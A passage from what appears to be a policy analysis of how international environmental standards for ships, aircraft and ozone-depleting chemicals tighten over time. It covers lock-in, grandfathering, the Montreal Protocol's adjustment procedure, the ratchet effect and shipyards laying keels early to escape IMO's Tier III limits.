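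Phasing out single-hull tankers was expensive for owners. In 1990 and 1991 a double-hull tanker cost 20% to 25% more than a single-hull one, though it seemed the premium might fall to 10% by 1996 (Maritime Reporter, 1992). Double hulls also cost more to run, and owners lost the remaining working years of ships they had to scrap early. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that owners could hardly afford these costs. Between 1992 and 1995, freight rates averaged about 60% of what an owner needed to cover costs and earn a 10% return.

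Owners of the oldest tankers could postpone the expense by loading less oil, which allowed them to run a ship for 30 years instead of 25. With less oil on board, water would tend to push in through a tear instead of oil flowing out. The Council assumed that this would reduce a ship's capacity by 8%. It calculated that if all eligible owners chose the option, it would keep almost 90 million tonnes of tanker capacity in use in 2003, about a third of the fleet at the time of the study. It doubted that all of them would, because old ships needed expensive surveys and customers increasingly wanted modern ones.

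How a faster phase-out affected owners depended on their ships. The consultancy Poten & Partners said that it would bring "perpetual prosperity" to shipyards and owners of double-hull tankers at the expense of single-hull owners, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO plans to speed single-hulls' phase out; VLCCs hit hard*. Japan's transport ministry expected the proposals made before the 2001 decision to create demand for 80 million tonnes of new tankers by 2008 or 2010, and to raise freight rates in the meantime, Marine Link reported. Owners of modern ships would earn those higher rates. In 2006, Philippine shipowners were still asking for more time because of the cost, even though a tanker had just sunk there and caused a large spill, according to Marine Link's *Shipowners Balk at Double-hull Tankers Cost* (2006).

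### Efficiency rules for ships and aircraft in use

Since 2023, the IMO's efficiency index for existing ships (EEXI) has set requirements equivalent to those for new ships, according to Zero Carbon Shipping's *IMO Energy Efficiency Framework*. On paper, this applies the standards to ships already in use without waiting for them to be replaced.

The rule is expected to cut the fleet's CO2 emissions in 2030 by less than 2%, because many ships already sail too slowly for a limit on engine power to affect them. Compliance should therefore cost their owners little, so they have little reason to oppose the rule. Owners paid far more under the noise and tanker rules, because they had to change or scrap equipment they were using.

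Nobody has applied ICAO's CO2 standard to aircraft in use, but Graver and Rutherford (2018), in *U.S. Passenger Jets under ICAO's CO2 Standard, 2018-2038*, studied what would happen if the United States did so from 2028. They compared each airline's average aircraft with the in-production limit. Airlines with 82% of US demand in 2017 would comply through normal aircraft replacement, and two more, with 17% of demand, would need to improve by less than 2%. Only Allegiant, which specialises in flying old aircraft, would have to improve substantially. The limit would be weak even if it applied to the whole fleet, so Graver and Rutherford suggest tightening it by 1% a year after 2028.

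The rule would be much stricter if every aircraft had to pass individually. New wingtips and engine upgrades typically cut an aircraft's CO2 score by 3% to 5%. This could bring many Airbus A320s below the limit, but not the Boeing 767-300ER, which exceeds it by 10% to 15%. An airline could also have an aircraft certified for a lower take-off weight without changing the aircraft itself. Each 10% reduction in that weight improves the aircraft's margin by about 2%. Graver and Rutherford describe a compromise based on the US noise phase-out, in which airlines would move a growing percentage of their aircraft into more efficient tiers. They note that the US Environmental Protection Agency has the legal authority to regulate aircraft in use, but its 2021 rule covers only new ones.

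## When a weak first standard blocks a stronger one, and when it leads to one

A weak standard can last a long time without blocking a stronger one. The aircraft CO2 limits stayed the same for ten years, but ICAO's committee might have needed just as long to agree on strict limits if it had started with none. That would be delay, whereas lock-in is the stronger claim that the weak standard itself makes a strict one harder to reach than it would have been with no standard.

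The example of states A, B and C shows the difference. When A came to prefer 3, it would have accepted a standard as high as 6 if none had existed, but because a standard of 4 was already in force, it vetoed any increase. This is lock-in, and it kept the standard two points below what A would otherwise have accepted. If A still prefers 2, it would accept at most 4 with or without the existing standard, so the existing standard isn't what prevents a higher one.

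The first standard may also change what A wants. If compliance turns out to be easy and A comes to prefer 6, it will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from 6 than the existing 4 is. More generally, say A would have preferred level q at the review if there had been no standard, and prefers level p because there was one. Without the standard it accepts at most 2q. With the standard it accepts at most 2p − 4, provided p is above 4. The weak start therefore raises the ceiling only if

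p > q + 2

A's preferred level has to rise by more than half of the level in force, and a weak standard is unlikely to cause such a large rise. But this obstacle exists only because A has a veto, and it disappears under majority voting.

### Technologies that improve with use

In a 1989 article on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in. Many technologies get cheaper or better as more people adopt them, because manufacturers gain experience, factories grow and repairers specialise. Economists call this increasing returns.

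Suppose half of all buyers value technology X 10 points above technology Y, and the other half value Y 10 points above X. Each sale of a technology makes it worth one point more to everyone, and buyers arrive in random order. If Y gets more than 10 sales ahead, even the buyers who initially preferred X choose Y, and X never sells again. The winner therefore depends on the chance order of early buyers, and it may be the technology with less potential.

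A weak standard could tip the market in this way if the cheapest technology that meets it can never meet a stricter standard. Hushkits come close to this, since they brought old aircraft just under the noise limit and could do little more. But if engineers can keep improving the technology, increasing returns make later tightening cheaper. A standard also has to change what people buy to tip a market, and the aircraft CO2 standard required so little that it can hardly have given any technology a decisive lead.

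Gregory Unruh extended the idea to institutions in a 2000 article on what he called carbon lock-in. Petrol cars depend on filling stations, mechanics, road agencies, engineering courses and fuel taxes, which all give people reasons to keep buying petrol cars. In a 2002 article, he argued that pressure to leave such a system would probably have to come from outside it.

International standards rely on test procedures, certificates and trained inspectors, which probably make it harder to change what a standard measures than how strict it is. States can make a standard stricter by changing a number and keeping everything else, as IMO did when it tightened its index for container ships. If they change what is measured, they have to rebuild the system of testing and inspection. IMO took more than twenty years to move from limiting tankers' oil discharges to requiring separate ballast tanks.

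### Owners and the agreed level

Owners who have paid to comply with one requirement have a reason to resist the next. The US airlines had a reasonable complaint about the later rule only because they had already paid for hushkits to comply with the earlier one.

The weaker a standard is, though, the fewer owners can complain in this way. If a standard doesn't change what manufacturers build, owners would have the same aircraft and ships without it, and would oppose a strict rule just as firmly. The standard may still give them a better argument, since they can point out that their equipment is legal. Other owners want stricter rules. For example, owners of double-hull tankers stood to earn more once their single-hull competitors had to leave the market.

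The agreed level can also become the reference point for the next talks, whether through a veto, as in the three-state example, or because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Delegates may then treat any step up from the current level as a loss, even if they would have accepted the higher level at the outset. The aircraft talks are consistent with this second explanation. From 2035, in-production aircraft between 70 and 115 tonnes will have to meet the limit that ICAO agreed for new designs in 2016. But reusing an old limit also saves work, and nobody can observe what delegates would have agreed if they had started afresh in 2025.

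### How exemptions keep old units in use

Grandfathering is the mechanism with the best evidence. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005), the economist Robert Stavins studies vintage-differentiated regulation, under which a unit's requirements depend on when it entered service. He attributes its appeal to efficiency, fairness and simple politics. Owners of existing equipment have little reason to oppose a rule that exempts them.

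The exemption has a side effect that Howard Gruenspecht described for cars in 1982. If a stricter requirement makes new cars more expensive, people keep their old ones longer. This is known as the Gruenspecht effect.

A stricter standard can increase pollution if it leads people to keep old products longer. Suppose an old car emits 10 units of pollution a year and its owner is about to replace it with a new one that emits 1, or 15 units over the next 15 years. A stricter standard then halves the emissions of new cars to 0.5 units a year but raises their price, so the owner waits a year to buy one. Emissions over the same 15 years rise to 10 + 14 × 0.5 = 17 units. If the owner waits only three months, total emissions are about 10 units, and the stricter standard still helps. The risk is greatest when new products are already far cleaner than old ones, because improving the new ones then removes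 little pollution compared with what the old ones emit while they stay in use.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews empirical studies, which confirm that such regulation delays the replacement of durable goods, raises the total cost of reducing pollution, and in some cases holds back environmental progress.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues examined US exhaust standards in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, using half a century of data and several research designs. New vehicles now emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than they did in 1967, when the standards began, and the standards caused most of that decline. But older vehicles produce most of the emissions, and the standards don't encourage owners to scrap them. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* adds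 that the pollution from an old vehicle often costs society more than the vehicle is worth. The data on old vehicles come from places that inspect exhausts, so their emissions may be higher elsewhere.

Two of the same economists, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem, estimated the size of the Gruenspecht effect for fuel economy in a 2015 article, *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*. They used US data on registrations and prices of used vehicles. When petrol becomes more expensive, cars that use a lot of fuel lose value compared with efficient ones of the same age, which let the economists measure how a car's value affects whether its owner scraps it. If a used car is worth 10% more, its owner is about 7% less likely to scrap it. They then put this response into a model of fuel-economy standards and found that 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared because people kept old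 cars longer.

On these figures, the effect takes away a modest part of the benefit of stricter rules for new cars. It could be larger for products that cost more to replace or last longer. Grandfathering therefore makes a stricter requirement easier to adopt, because owners of old units have no reason to object, but it also reduces what the requirement achieves.

### How the ozone treaty tightened

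The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a modest first standard that led to a strict one. It controls halons, which are used to put out fires, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. According to the OECD, scientists first proposed in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the United States banned them in non-essential aerosols in 1978. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer.

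States signed the treaty in September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) limited each country's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and placed similar limits on production. Countries weight the tonnage of each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. Because the limits apply to the weighted total, a country can choose which CFCs to cut first.

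The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze, starting in 1992.

The parties tightened the schedule in London in June 1990. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Marine Mammal Commission, 1990) lowered the limit to 50% in 1995, 15% in 1997 and zero in 2000. The parties tightened it again in Copenhagen in November 1992. *Annex I* (UN Environment Programme, 1992) set the limit at 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. Halons had to reach zero in 1994, with the same exception.

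The table shows how much a developed country could consume under each version, as a percentage of its 1986 level. Where a limit changed mid-year, the figure is the average for that year.

| Year | 1987 text | 1990 text | 1992 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
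| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 575 | 345 | 150 |

Over these eight years, the original treaty allowed as much consumption as 5.75 years at the 1986 rate. The London text reduced this to 3.45 years and the Copenhagen text to 1.5. The London text was slightly looser than the original at first, because it dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993. That extra time may have made reluctant states more willing to accept a total phase-out, but the Copenhagen text removed most of it before it began.

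### The rules that made tightening easier

The 1987 text made the second cut the default. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the 50% limit would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise.

The parties also had to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to convene expert panels on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. In London they scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". IMO's review clauses, by contrast, required amendments only if states thought them necessary.

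After an assessment, the parties could change the schedule through a procedure called adjustment. They first had to seek consensus. If that failed, two thirds of those voting could decide, as long as they represented at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision bound every party six months after the treaty's depositary circulated it, without new ratification. A stricter schedule needed support from parties with a smaller share of consumption than cancelling the 50% cut did.

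*Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* calls the adjustment procedure instrumental in the treaty's development. It also says parties can opt out of an adjustment, but the treaty makes adjustments binding on all parties and allows no reservations. A state that strongly disagreed could still withdraw after a few years.

The voting rule has since changed. In the current version of UNEP's *Article 2*, a two-thirds vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Consumption no longer counts, so a few large consumers can't block a decision, but either group of countries can.

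Adjustments work only for substances already in the treaty. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* says the Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993. The amendment that states agreed at the same meeting, which added new substances, entered into force on 14 June 1994, according to InforMEA's *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)* (1992). By September 2007, only 178 of the treaty's 191 parties had ratified the amendment.

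Trade restrictions gave states a reason to join. *Article 4* of the original UNEP treaty required parties to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Parties also had to list products containing these substances, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it complied fully with the treaty. The threat was fairly credible because imposing the bans also protected a party's own industry from competitors that did not have to cut production.

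Developing countries got more time and, later, money. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person could delay each step by ten years. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) describes how the London meeting also set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. By 2007 donors had pledged over $2 billion. Theorists recommend such side payments for reluctant states, and the parties promised them at the same meeting where they agreed to end CFC production. Under UNEP's *Article 2A*, other countries could keep making some CFCs for developing countries' basic needs until 2010.

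### Was it the design, or the science and the substitutes?

Countries might have tightened the treaty even with worse rules. In March 1988, before the treaty entered into force, a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. Later that month Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Companies that had substitutes to sell could profit from a ban on CFCs, which were cheaper. If Murdoch and Sandler are right, countries were already prepared to make the first cuts when they signed.

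The 1992 decision fits this account. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* says reports of faster ozone loss spurred the meeting to bring forward the phase-out. Chemical Week's *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* notes that the new dates brought the treaty into line with plans the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year. For these countries, the adjustment seems to have confirmed a decision they had already made.

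But the same dates soon applied to every other developed country in the treaty, and neither the science nor the substitutes explain why. The adjustment procedure required no new ratifications. If it had, reluctant governments could have waited, as many did with the amendments. The procedure also meant that new evidence came before a meeting that could act on it.

The treaty's rules on methyl bromide, a pesticide, help to separate the two explanations. States added it in 1992 and could adjust its schedule as they could for CFCs, but farmers had more trouble replacing it. Developed countries were due to end its use in 2005, except for critical uses without a feasible alternative. In 2003 the parties could not agree on these exemptions and had to call the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, where they allowed exemptions for 2005 only and capped new production for these uses at 30% of the 1991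 level. They needed a second extraordinary meeting to settle the exemptions for 2006. In 2005 they put off a European proposal to change the schedule for developing countries.

So the same procedure worked quickly when substitutes were available and slowly when users said they had none. The rules allowed a majority to bind everyone, but only once that majority was willing. Most plausibly, science and substitutes created support for a phase-out among the largest producers, while the treaty's design allowed states to act on that support within months and extend the phase-out to others. The CFC case alone can't show how much each contributed, because both were present from the start.

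### The problem of interim substitutes

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were among the chemicals that replaced CFCs, also destroy ozone, but much less of it. HCFC-22, the most common, has about a twentieth of the effect of a CFC. States accepted HCFCs as a temporary solution and added them to the treaty in 1992. The *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) gives the schedule for developed countries, with a freeze in 1996 and limits of 65% of the baseline in 2004, 35% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and 0.5% in 2020. Under the rules that applied before 2007, developing countries had to stop increasing production by 2016 but did not have to end consumption until 2040.

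In the meantime, HCFC production in developing countries grew. IISD (2008) links this partly to an unintended effect of the Kyoto Protocol. Factories could earn carbon credits by destroying a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which made HCFC-22 more profitable to produce.

In September 2007, twenty years after they signed the treaty, the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out. Many delegations supported a faster phase-out, and the United States emphasised that it would also slow climate change. China warned about a lack of alternatives and economic harm, while Colombia and Brazil said the faster schedule would depend on funding. EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* quotes President Bush as saying that developed and developing countries had reached consensus.

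UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* changed the limits for developed countries very little. Their limit for 2010 fell from 35% to 25%, and they could still use 0.5% to service old equipment from 2020 to 2030. Most of the acceleration applied to developing countries. They had to freeze production and consumption in 2013, then cut them by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. They had to complete the phase-out in 2030, except for an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040. Their baseline was the average of 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future, so a country could raise its own limit by producing more in those years.

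As part of the agreement, the parties promised the Multilateral Fund enough money to meet all agreed extra costs. They also told it to change its rules on second conversions, by factories that had already converted from CFCs to HCFCs and now had to convert again. This is good evidence of lock-in, because the first phase-out had encouraged companies to invest in an interim technology, and these investments made the next step more expensive. But the lock-in did not prevent tightening, because the donors were willing to pay and the adjustment bound everyone from 14 May 2008.

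Many companies replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Greenpeace had warned against this switch at the 2007 meeting. Because of their effect on the climate, the parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to bring HFCs into the treaty. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries have to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have to cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group, which includes India, by 85% by 2047.

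Because HFCs were new to the treaty, the parties could not use an adjustment to control them. They needed the Kigali Amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. To deal with holdouts, the current version of UNEP's *Article 4* treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance as a non-party for that substance, which subjects it to trade bans. For HFCs, these bans do not start until 2033. Kigali shows that a treaty can expand beyond its original scope, but that the process is slower than tightening controls it already has.

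The treaty was weakest on CFCs in old equipment. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals already inside a manufactured product. A refrigerator built before the phase-out could stay in use, and its CFCs could escape when it leaked or was scrapped. In 2007 Greenpeace was still asking states to require the recovery and destruction of these CFCs.

The phase-out had ended new CFC production almost everywhere, but equipment and foams made before it kept releasing CFCs. In a 2020 article, Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated how much remained in these products. They concluded that if nobody collects it, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of CO2.

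A limit on the chemical did affect some old equipment. A leaking refrigerator needs refilling, so its owner has a reason to replace it when the chemical becomes scarce and expensive. This works against the Gruenspecht effect, in which stricter rules for new products make old ones more attractive to keep. But insulating foam never needs refilling, so scarcity gives owners no reason to remove it.

### When a weak start helps

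A weak first standard is most likely to lead to a stronger one when states can raise it without the consent of those who would lose from the change. The ozone treaty allowed this with a two-thirds vote. ICAO and IMO usually decide by consensus, which makes their existing standards much harder to raise.

A weak standard is also more likely to lead to a stronger one if companies learn from the first requirement how to meet the next, or expect to profit from the next, as Du Pont and its competitors could by selling substitutes for CFCs. If the cheapest way to comply can't be improved much, as with hushkits, companies that bought the equipment to meet the first requirement will oppose the second. HCFCs were an intermediate case. They made the later phase-out more expensive, but waiting for a perfect substitute would have kept CFCs in production longer. Since HCFCs do far less damage than CFCs,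 starting with them was probably right.

How long products last also matters, because exempt units can weaken the effect of a later requirement for decades. Negotiators can reduce this problem by setting an end date for the exemption in the first agreement, before owners invest on the assumption that it is permanent, or by limiting something that old units need to keep running.

The aircraft CO2 standard looks more like delay than lock-in. It barely changed what manufacturers built, so it created few investments for them to defend, and its measure made the 2026 revision easier to write. Its main harm may have been political, because a government that has adopted a standard can say it has dealt with the problem, which may reduce the pressure for a stricter one. That would also be lock-in, but it is hard to detect, and the committee's consensus rule and three-year cycle could equally explain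 the slow progress towards the 2026 limits.

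## When to tighten

Waiting to tighten a requirement can make sense. States that wait may learn what compliance costs, or spare manufacturers from buying equipment that a better technology will soon replace. But factories meanwhile keep building units to the old level, so whether waiting is worth it depends largely on how long those units stay in use.

### What waiting buys

Suppose a factory builds one unit now and another in five years. A unit built to the old level does $1 million more damage each year of its life than one built to a stricter level. Meeting the stricter level adds either $4 million or $20 million to the cost of each unit, with equal probability, so the expected added cost is $12 million. Nobody knows which yet, but everyone will before the factory builds the second unit.

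States can irreversibly tighten the standard for both units now, or they can wait and tighten it for the second unit only if that turns out to be worthwhile.

If units last 10 years, tightening now costs an expected $12 million per unit and avoids $10 million of damage, so states expect to lose $4 million over the two units. If they wait, they do nothing about the first unit. For the second, there is an even chance that compliance costs $4 million, in which case they tighten and gain $6 million. Otherwise they leave the requirement alone. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $3 million.

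| Life of a unit | Expected gain from tightening now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −$4 million | $3 million |
| 14 years | $4 million | $5 million |
| 16 years | $8 million | $6 million |
| 25 years | $26 million | $13 million |

Tightening now becomes better than waiting once units last just under 15 years. At 14 years, the stricter level is already worth its expected cost, but waiting is still better because it lets states avoid the expensive case. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open option value. If units last 20 years or more, learning the cost first has no value, because the stricter level pays for itself even at $20 million.

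Two assumptions favour waiting here. The first is that states cannot relax the requirement later. If they could, tightening now would be better for any life above 12 years. The second is that the cost becomes known even if nobody builds to the stricter level, but manufacturers often learn it only by building. If states can relax the requirement and only building reveals the cost, tightening now is better even for a life of 10 years. States would expect to lose $2 million on the first unit, but what they learn would be worth $3 million on the second.

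Ships and airliners last long enough to favour early tightening, provided that the stricter requirement would change what manufacturers build.

### How long manufacturers need

The example also assumes that the factory can comply at once. ICAO's environment committee analyzed the aircraft limits it recommended in 2025 using two models with different assumptions about lead time, the time manufacturers need to respond. In the A1 model, manufacturers respond as soon as a limit applies, while in M.07 they respond late because new technology takes time to reach the market.

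The committee tested seven CO2 limits for new designs, from A, the mildest, to G, the strictest. Owen reports that 76% of aircraft could meet limit A without modification, but only 38% could meet limit D. Under A1, stricter limits cut emissions more, with a particularly large drop at D, but under M.07, D and G cut emissions less than some milder limits.

The large drop and the poor result both come from how the models treat a market segment in which no aircraft can comply. A1 had such a segment at limit D, and it assumed that airlines would switch to larger aircraft from the next segment, so they would make fewer flights and burn less fuel. M.07 assumes that the segment goes back to the aircraft of 2029, so the limit achieves nothing there.

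Suppose there are three aircraft segments, each emitting 100 units. A mild limit cuts emissions by 5 units in each, or 15 in total. A strict limit cuts 7 units in each of two segments, but no aircraft in the third can meet it. If the third segment keeps its old aircraft, the strict limit saves 14 units, one fewer than the mild limit. If larger aircraft take over and save 10 units there, the strict limit saves 24.

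The poor results for D and G under M.07 therefore depend heavily on this rule. E and F, which are both stricter than D, still cut emissions strongly, so the results don't show that strict limits generally backfire. The best option also differs between the models. In A1 it is D with the strictest noise limit, while in M.07 F with a milder noise limit ranks highest on cost and CO2. The top rankings stayed the same when the committee changed the discount rate from 3% to 7% or 9%, so the choice of model mattered more than the discount rate.

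M.07's rule is plausible for new designs, because a manufacturer that can't meet the limit may drop the new design and keep selling an older type, as Hameed and Rutherford warn. But the analysis runs to 2050, and it seems pessimistic to assume that a segment would go two decades without a solution. A1 may be too optimistic, since airlines can't always fill a larger aircraft. Owen expects the actual outcome to fall between the two.

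The rule would make little sense for an in-production limit, which stops manufacturers from selling the old aircraft. The committee modelled those limits only with A1.

### Hiding what is possible

Regulators who wait for evidence before tightening a standard usually get it from manufacturers' performance. Manufacturers know that if they do well, they may face a stricter requirement next time, so they have a reason to do less well than they could, which economists call the ratchet effect.

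The idea comes from central planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year. In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman studied examples in which the planner commits to a rule for revising targets. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole considered a planner who makes no such commitment, an assumption they thought more realistic.

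In their model, the planner does not know whether a firm is highly productive, so the planner has to pay enough to keep an unproductive firm operating. A productive firm makes a profit on those terms. The planner sets new terms after seeing what the firm produces in the first period. A productive firm that has revealed itself then loses its profit, so it may prefer to produce less and pass for an unproductive one. The planner may have to offer better terms in the first period to make honesty worthwhile.

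The same logic applies to a product standard. Suppose a shipyard could make its ships 10% more fuel-efficient and earn an extra $3 million from customers. If it expects regulators to respond with a stricter requirement that would cost it $5 million, it will hold the improvement back. If regulators had fixed the next requirement in advance, the yard would gain nothing by holding back.

Shipping organisations made a version of this argument in 2016 against tightening an efficiency index, but many shipyards had already beaten the existing requirement by a wide margin, presumably because buyers wanted ships that used less fuel. When a yard has many competitors, its own performance also has less effect on the next requirement. The ratchet effect is probably stronger where customers don't pay for better performance, since a firm then loses little by hiding what it can do.

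### Investing before the next negotiation

States face a similar problem when they negotiate with each other. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models countries that agree on caps for their greenhouse gas emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others ask it to accept a lower cap. According to the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Designing Climate Treaties*, the lower cap is efficient and fair once the country has invested. But a country that expects to be asked for a lower cap will invest less.

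Suppose a wind farm costs a country $10 million and would save it $12 million if its cap stayed the same. If the country expects the next negotiation to lower the cap enough to take away half of that saving, it won't build the wind farm, because it would keep only $6 million. This is known as the hold-up problem, because countries that have invested little can hold up the talks until they get easier terms. The country would build the wind farm if the cap lasted as long as the wind farm did.

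In Harstad's model, short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement at all. This happens when the cost of investment is above a threshold, and the threshold is proportional to

1 − δq

Here q is the share of the technology that survives from one period to the next, and δ is the weight countries give to the next period. If nothing survives, the expression equals 1. If 90% survives and δ is 0.95, it falls to about 0.15, so short agreements do harm even when investment costs much less. Long-lived equipment therefore strengthens the case for long agreements.

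Uncertainty, however, favors a shorter agreement, because states don't know what the right caps will be decades from now. Harstad's best length for an agreement is therefore longer when the hold-up problem is severe and shorter when the future is harder to predict. If states settle for a short agreement, its caps should be stricter, to make up for the weaker incentive to invest.

States can also keep the old caps in force while they negotiate new ones. Harstad shows that they may do best to start with very strict caps and relax them later by agreement. A country that has invested can tolerate the strict caps, which strengthens its position in the talks. To an outsider, relaxing the caps could look like repeatedly breaking promises.

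This is all theory, and Harstad points out that there have been only two global climate agreements to learn from. The theory also fits product standards less well than national caps, because a ship standard sets the same level for every country's shipyards. A country whose yards have invested doesn't get a stricter standard, and its yards may even win orders away from those in other countries. The hold-up problem seems more relevant when lagging states bargain for exemptions or extra time.

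### Keels laid before the deadline

Manufacturers can also respond to a coming requirement by making as many products as possible qualify under the old one. The clearest case in shipping is Tier III, the strictest of IMO's limits on nitrogen oxides from ship engines. IMO agreed in 2008 that, from 2016, new ships would have to emit 80% less than the original limit allowed when sailing in designated emission control areas, such as the waters around North America.

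A ship counts as new from the date the yard lays its keel (the structure along the bottom of the hull) or reaches a similar stage of construction. Laying a keel is much quicker than building a ship. TradeWinds reported that at the end of 2015, shipbuilders in China and Japan placed up to 200 orders at their own yards, intending to sell the ships later without Tier III equipment.

The United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023) shows how common this was. Of the 9,518 ships it counted entering US ports in 2021, 535 had keels laid in 2014, 2,150 in 2015 and 8 in 2016. Only one of the 585 ships in the count that were completed in 2016 had a keel laid that year, and 529 of the 532 completed in 2017 had keels at least two years old. The figures imply that Tier III applied to at most about 14% of the ships completed between 2016 and 2020.

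The ships that called in 2021 had much the same age profile by year of completion as those that called in 2015, but they looked much older by the age of their keels.

The United States suggests a second explanation for the shortage of Tier III ships. Under the original rule, a ship built from 2016 would have had to meet Tier III in any control area that IMO created later, so owners had a reason to install the equipment even if they did not plan to sail to North America. In 2014 some states asked for more time. IMO kept the 2016 date for existing areas but gave each future area its own, later date. An owner could then build a ship to the old standard, use it elsewhere, and send a ship built before 2016 to North America.

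This probably contributed, and a count of ships in US ports can't fully separate the two explanations. But owners sent older ships to North America less often than expected, according to *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI*, which Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States submitted to IMO in 2024. Instead, shipyards laid huge numbers of keels in 2015 and were still using them for ships completed in 2022 or later.

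The same thing happened in Europe. In July 2017, IMO approved control areas in the Baltic and the North Sea, as HFW's *NOx Emissions in the Baltic Sea* (2019) describes. The rules applied to ships with keels laid from 2021, which gave shipyards about three and a half years' notice. Of the ships above 5,000 gross tonnes completed in 2021 and 2022, only 21% had a keel laid in 2021 or later and a Tier III certificate.

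Keels laid early are only part of the reason Tier III has disappointed. The pollution-control equipment often switches off when an engine runs at low power, so even ships that formally comply can pollute heavily near the coast, where they slow down.

By comparison, the limit on sulphur in fuel has applied to every ship in the North American area since 2015, whatever its age, so owners could gain nothing by laying a keel early. Studies cited by the United States found that fine particles from ships' heavy fuel fell by 79% on average at the monitoring sites they examined.

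IMO has now changed the rule for some new areas. DNV's *New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean* explains that a ship in the Norwegian Sea must meet Tier III if its owner ordered it on or after 1 March 2026, or if the yard delivers it on or after 1 March 2030. A ship without a building contract must comply if its keel is laid on or after 1 September 2026. Owners can still hurry to sign contracts before the March 2026 deadline, but their ships escape the rule only if they are delivered within four years of it.

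The area from Greenland to Portugal works the same way. According to DNV (2026), it covers ships ordered from 1 January 2027, eight months before the amendments enter into force, and ships delivered from 2031. In the Canadian Arctic, coverage still depends only on the date a ship's keel is laid.

A rush like this is a sign that a requirement is demanding, since nobody hurries to avoid one they would meet anyway. Lead time gives manufacturers a chance to develop new technology, but it also lets them stock up on exemptions.

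### Following technology or forcing it

The first aircraft CO2 standard was a technology-following rule. A technology-forcing rule requires something manufacturers can't yet supply at scale and gives them a deadline for developing it.

Rules that follow existing technology are safe, but they don't push manufacturers to improve faster, so a lot of possible progress may not happen. Hameed and Rutherford cite research suggesting that manufacturers could make new aircraft 2.2% more efficient each year until 2034 with technology that pays for itself, compared with a usual rate of about 1%.

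Tier III was closer to technology forcing. IMO announced a deep cut eight years ahead and scheduled a review to check that the technology would be ready. The review group recommended keeping the 2016 date. The deadline seems to have worked in that manufacturers had equipment to sell, but the keel rule let most shipowners put off buying it.

Forcing works only if manufacturers believe the deadline will hold. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a technology that will earn it $15 million if the rule starts on time and nothing if regulators postpone it. The firm will invest only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the rule will start on time. If most firms doubt that it will, few will be ready, and regulators may have to postpone it.

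Flexibility can make a demanding rule less risky. Besides averaging across products, Hameed and Rutherford suggest letting manufacturers bank credits, so a firm that beats the requirement early can use the surplus later. Banking would also give firms some reason to show what they can do, which would weaken the ratchet effect. Hameed and Rutherford also suggest separate limits for freighters, so that older cargo designs don't hold down the level for passenger aircraft.

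### Announced stages or frequent revision

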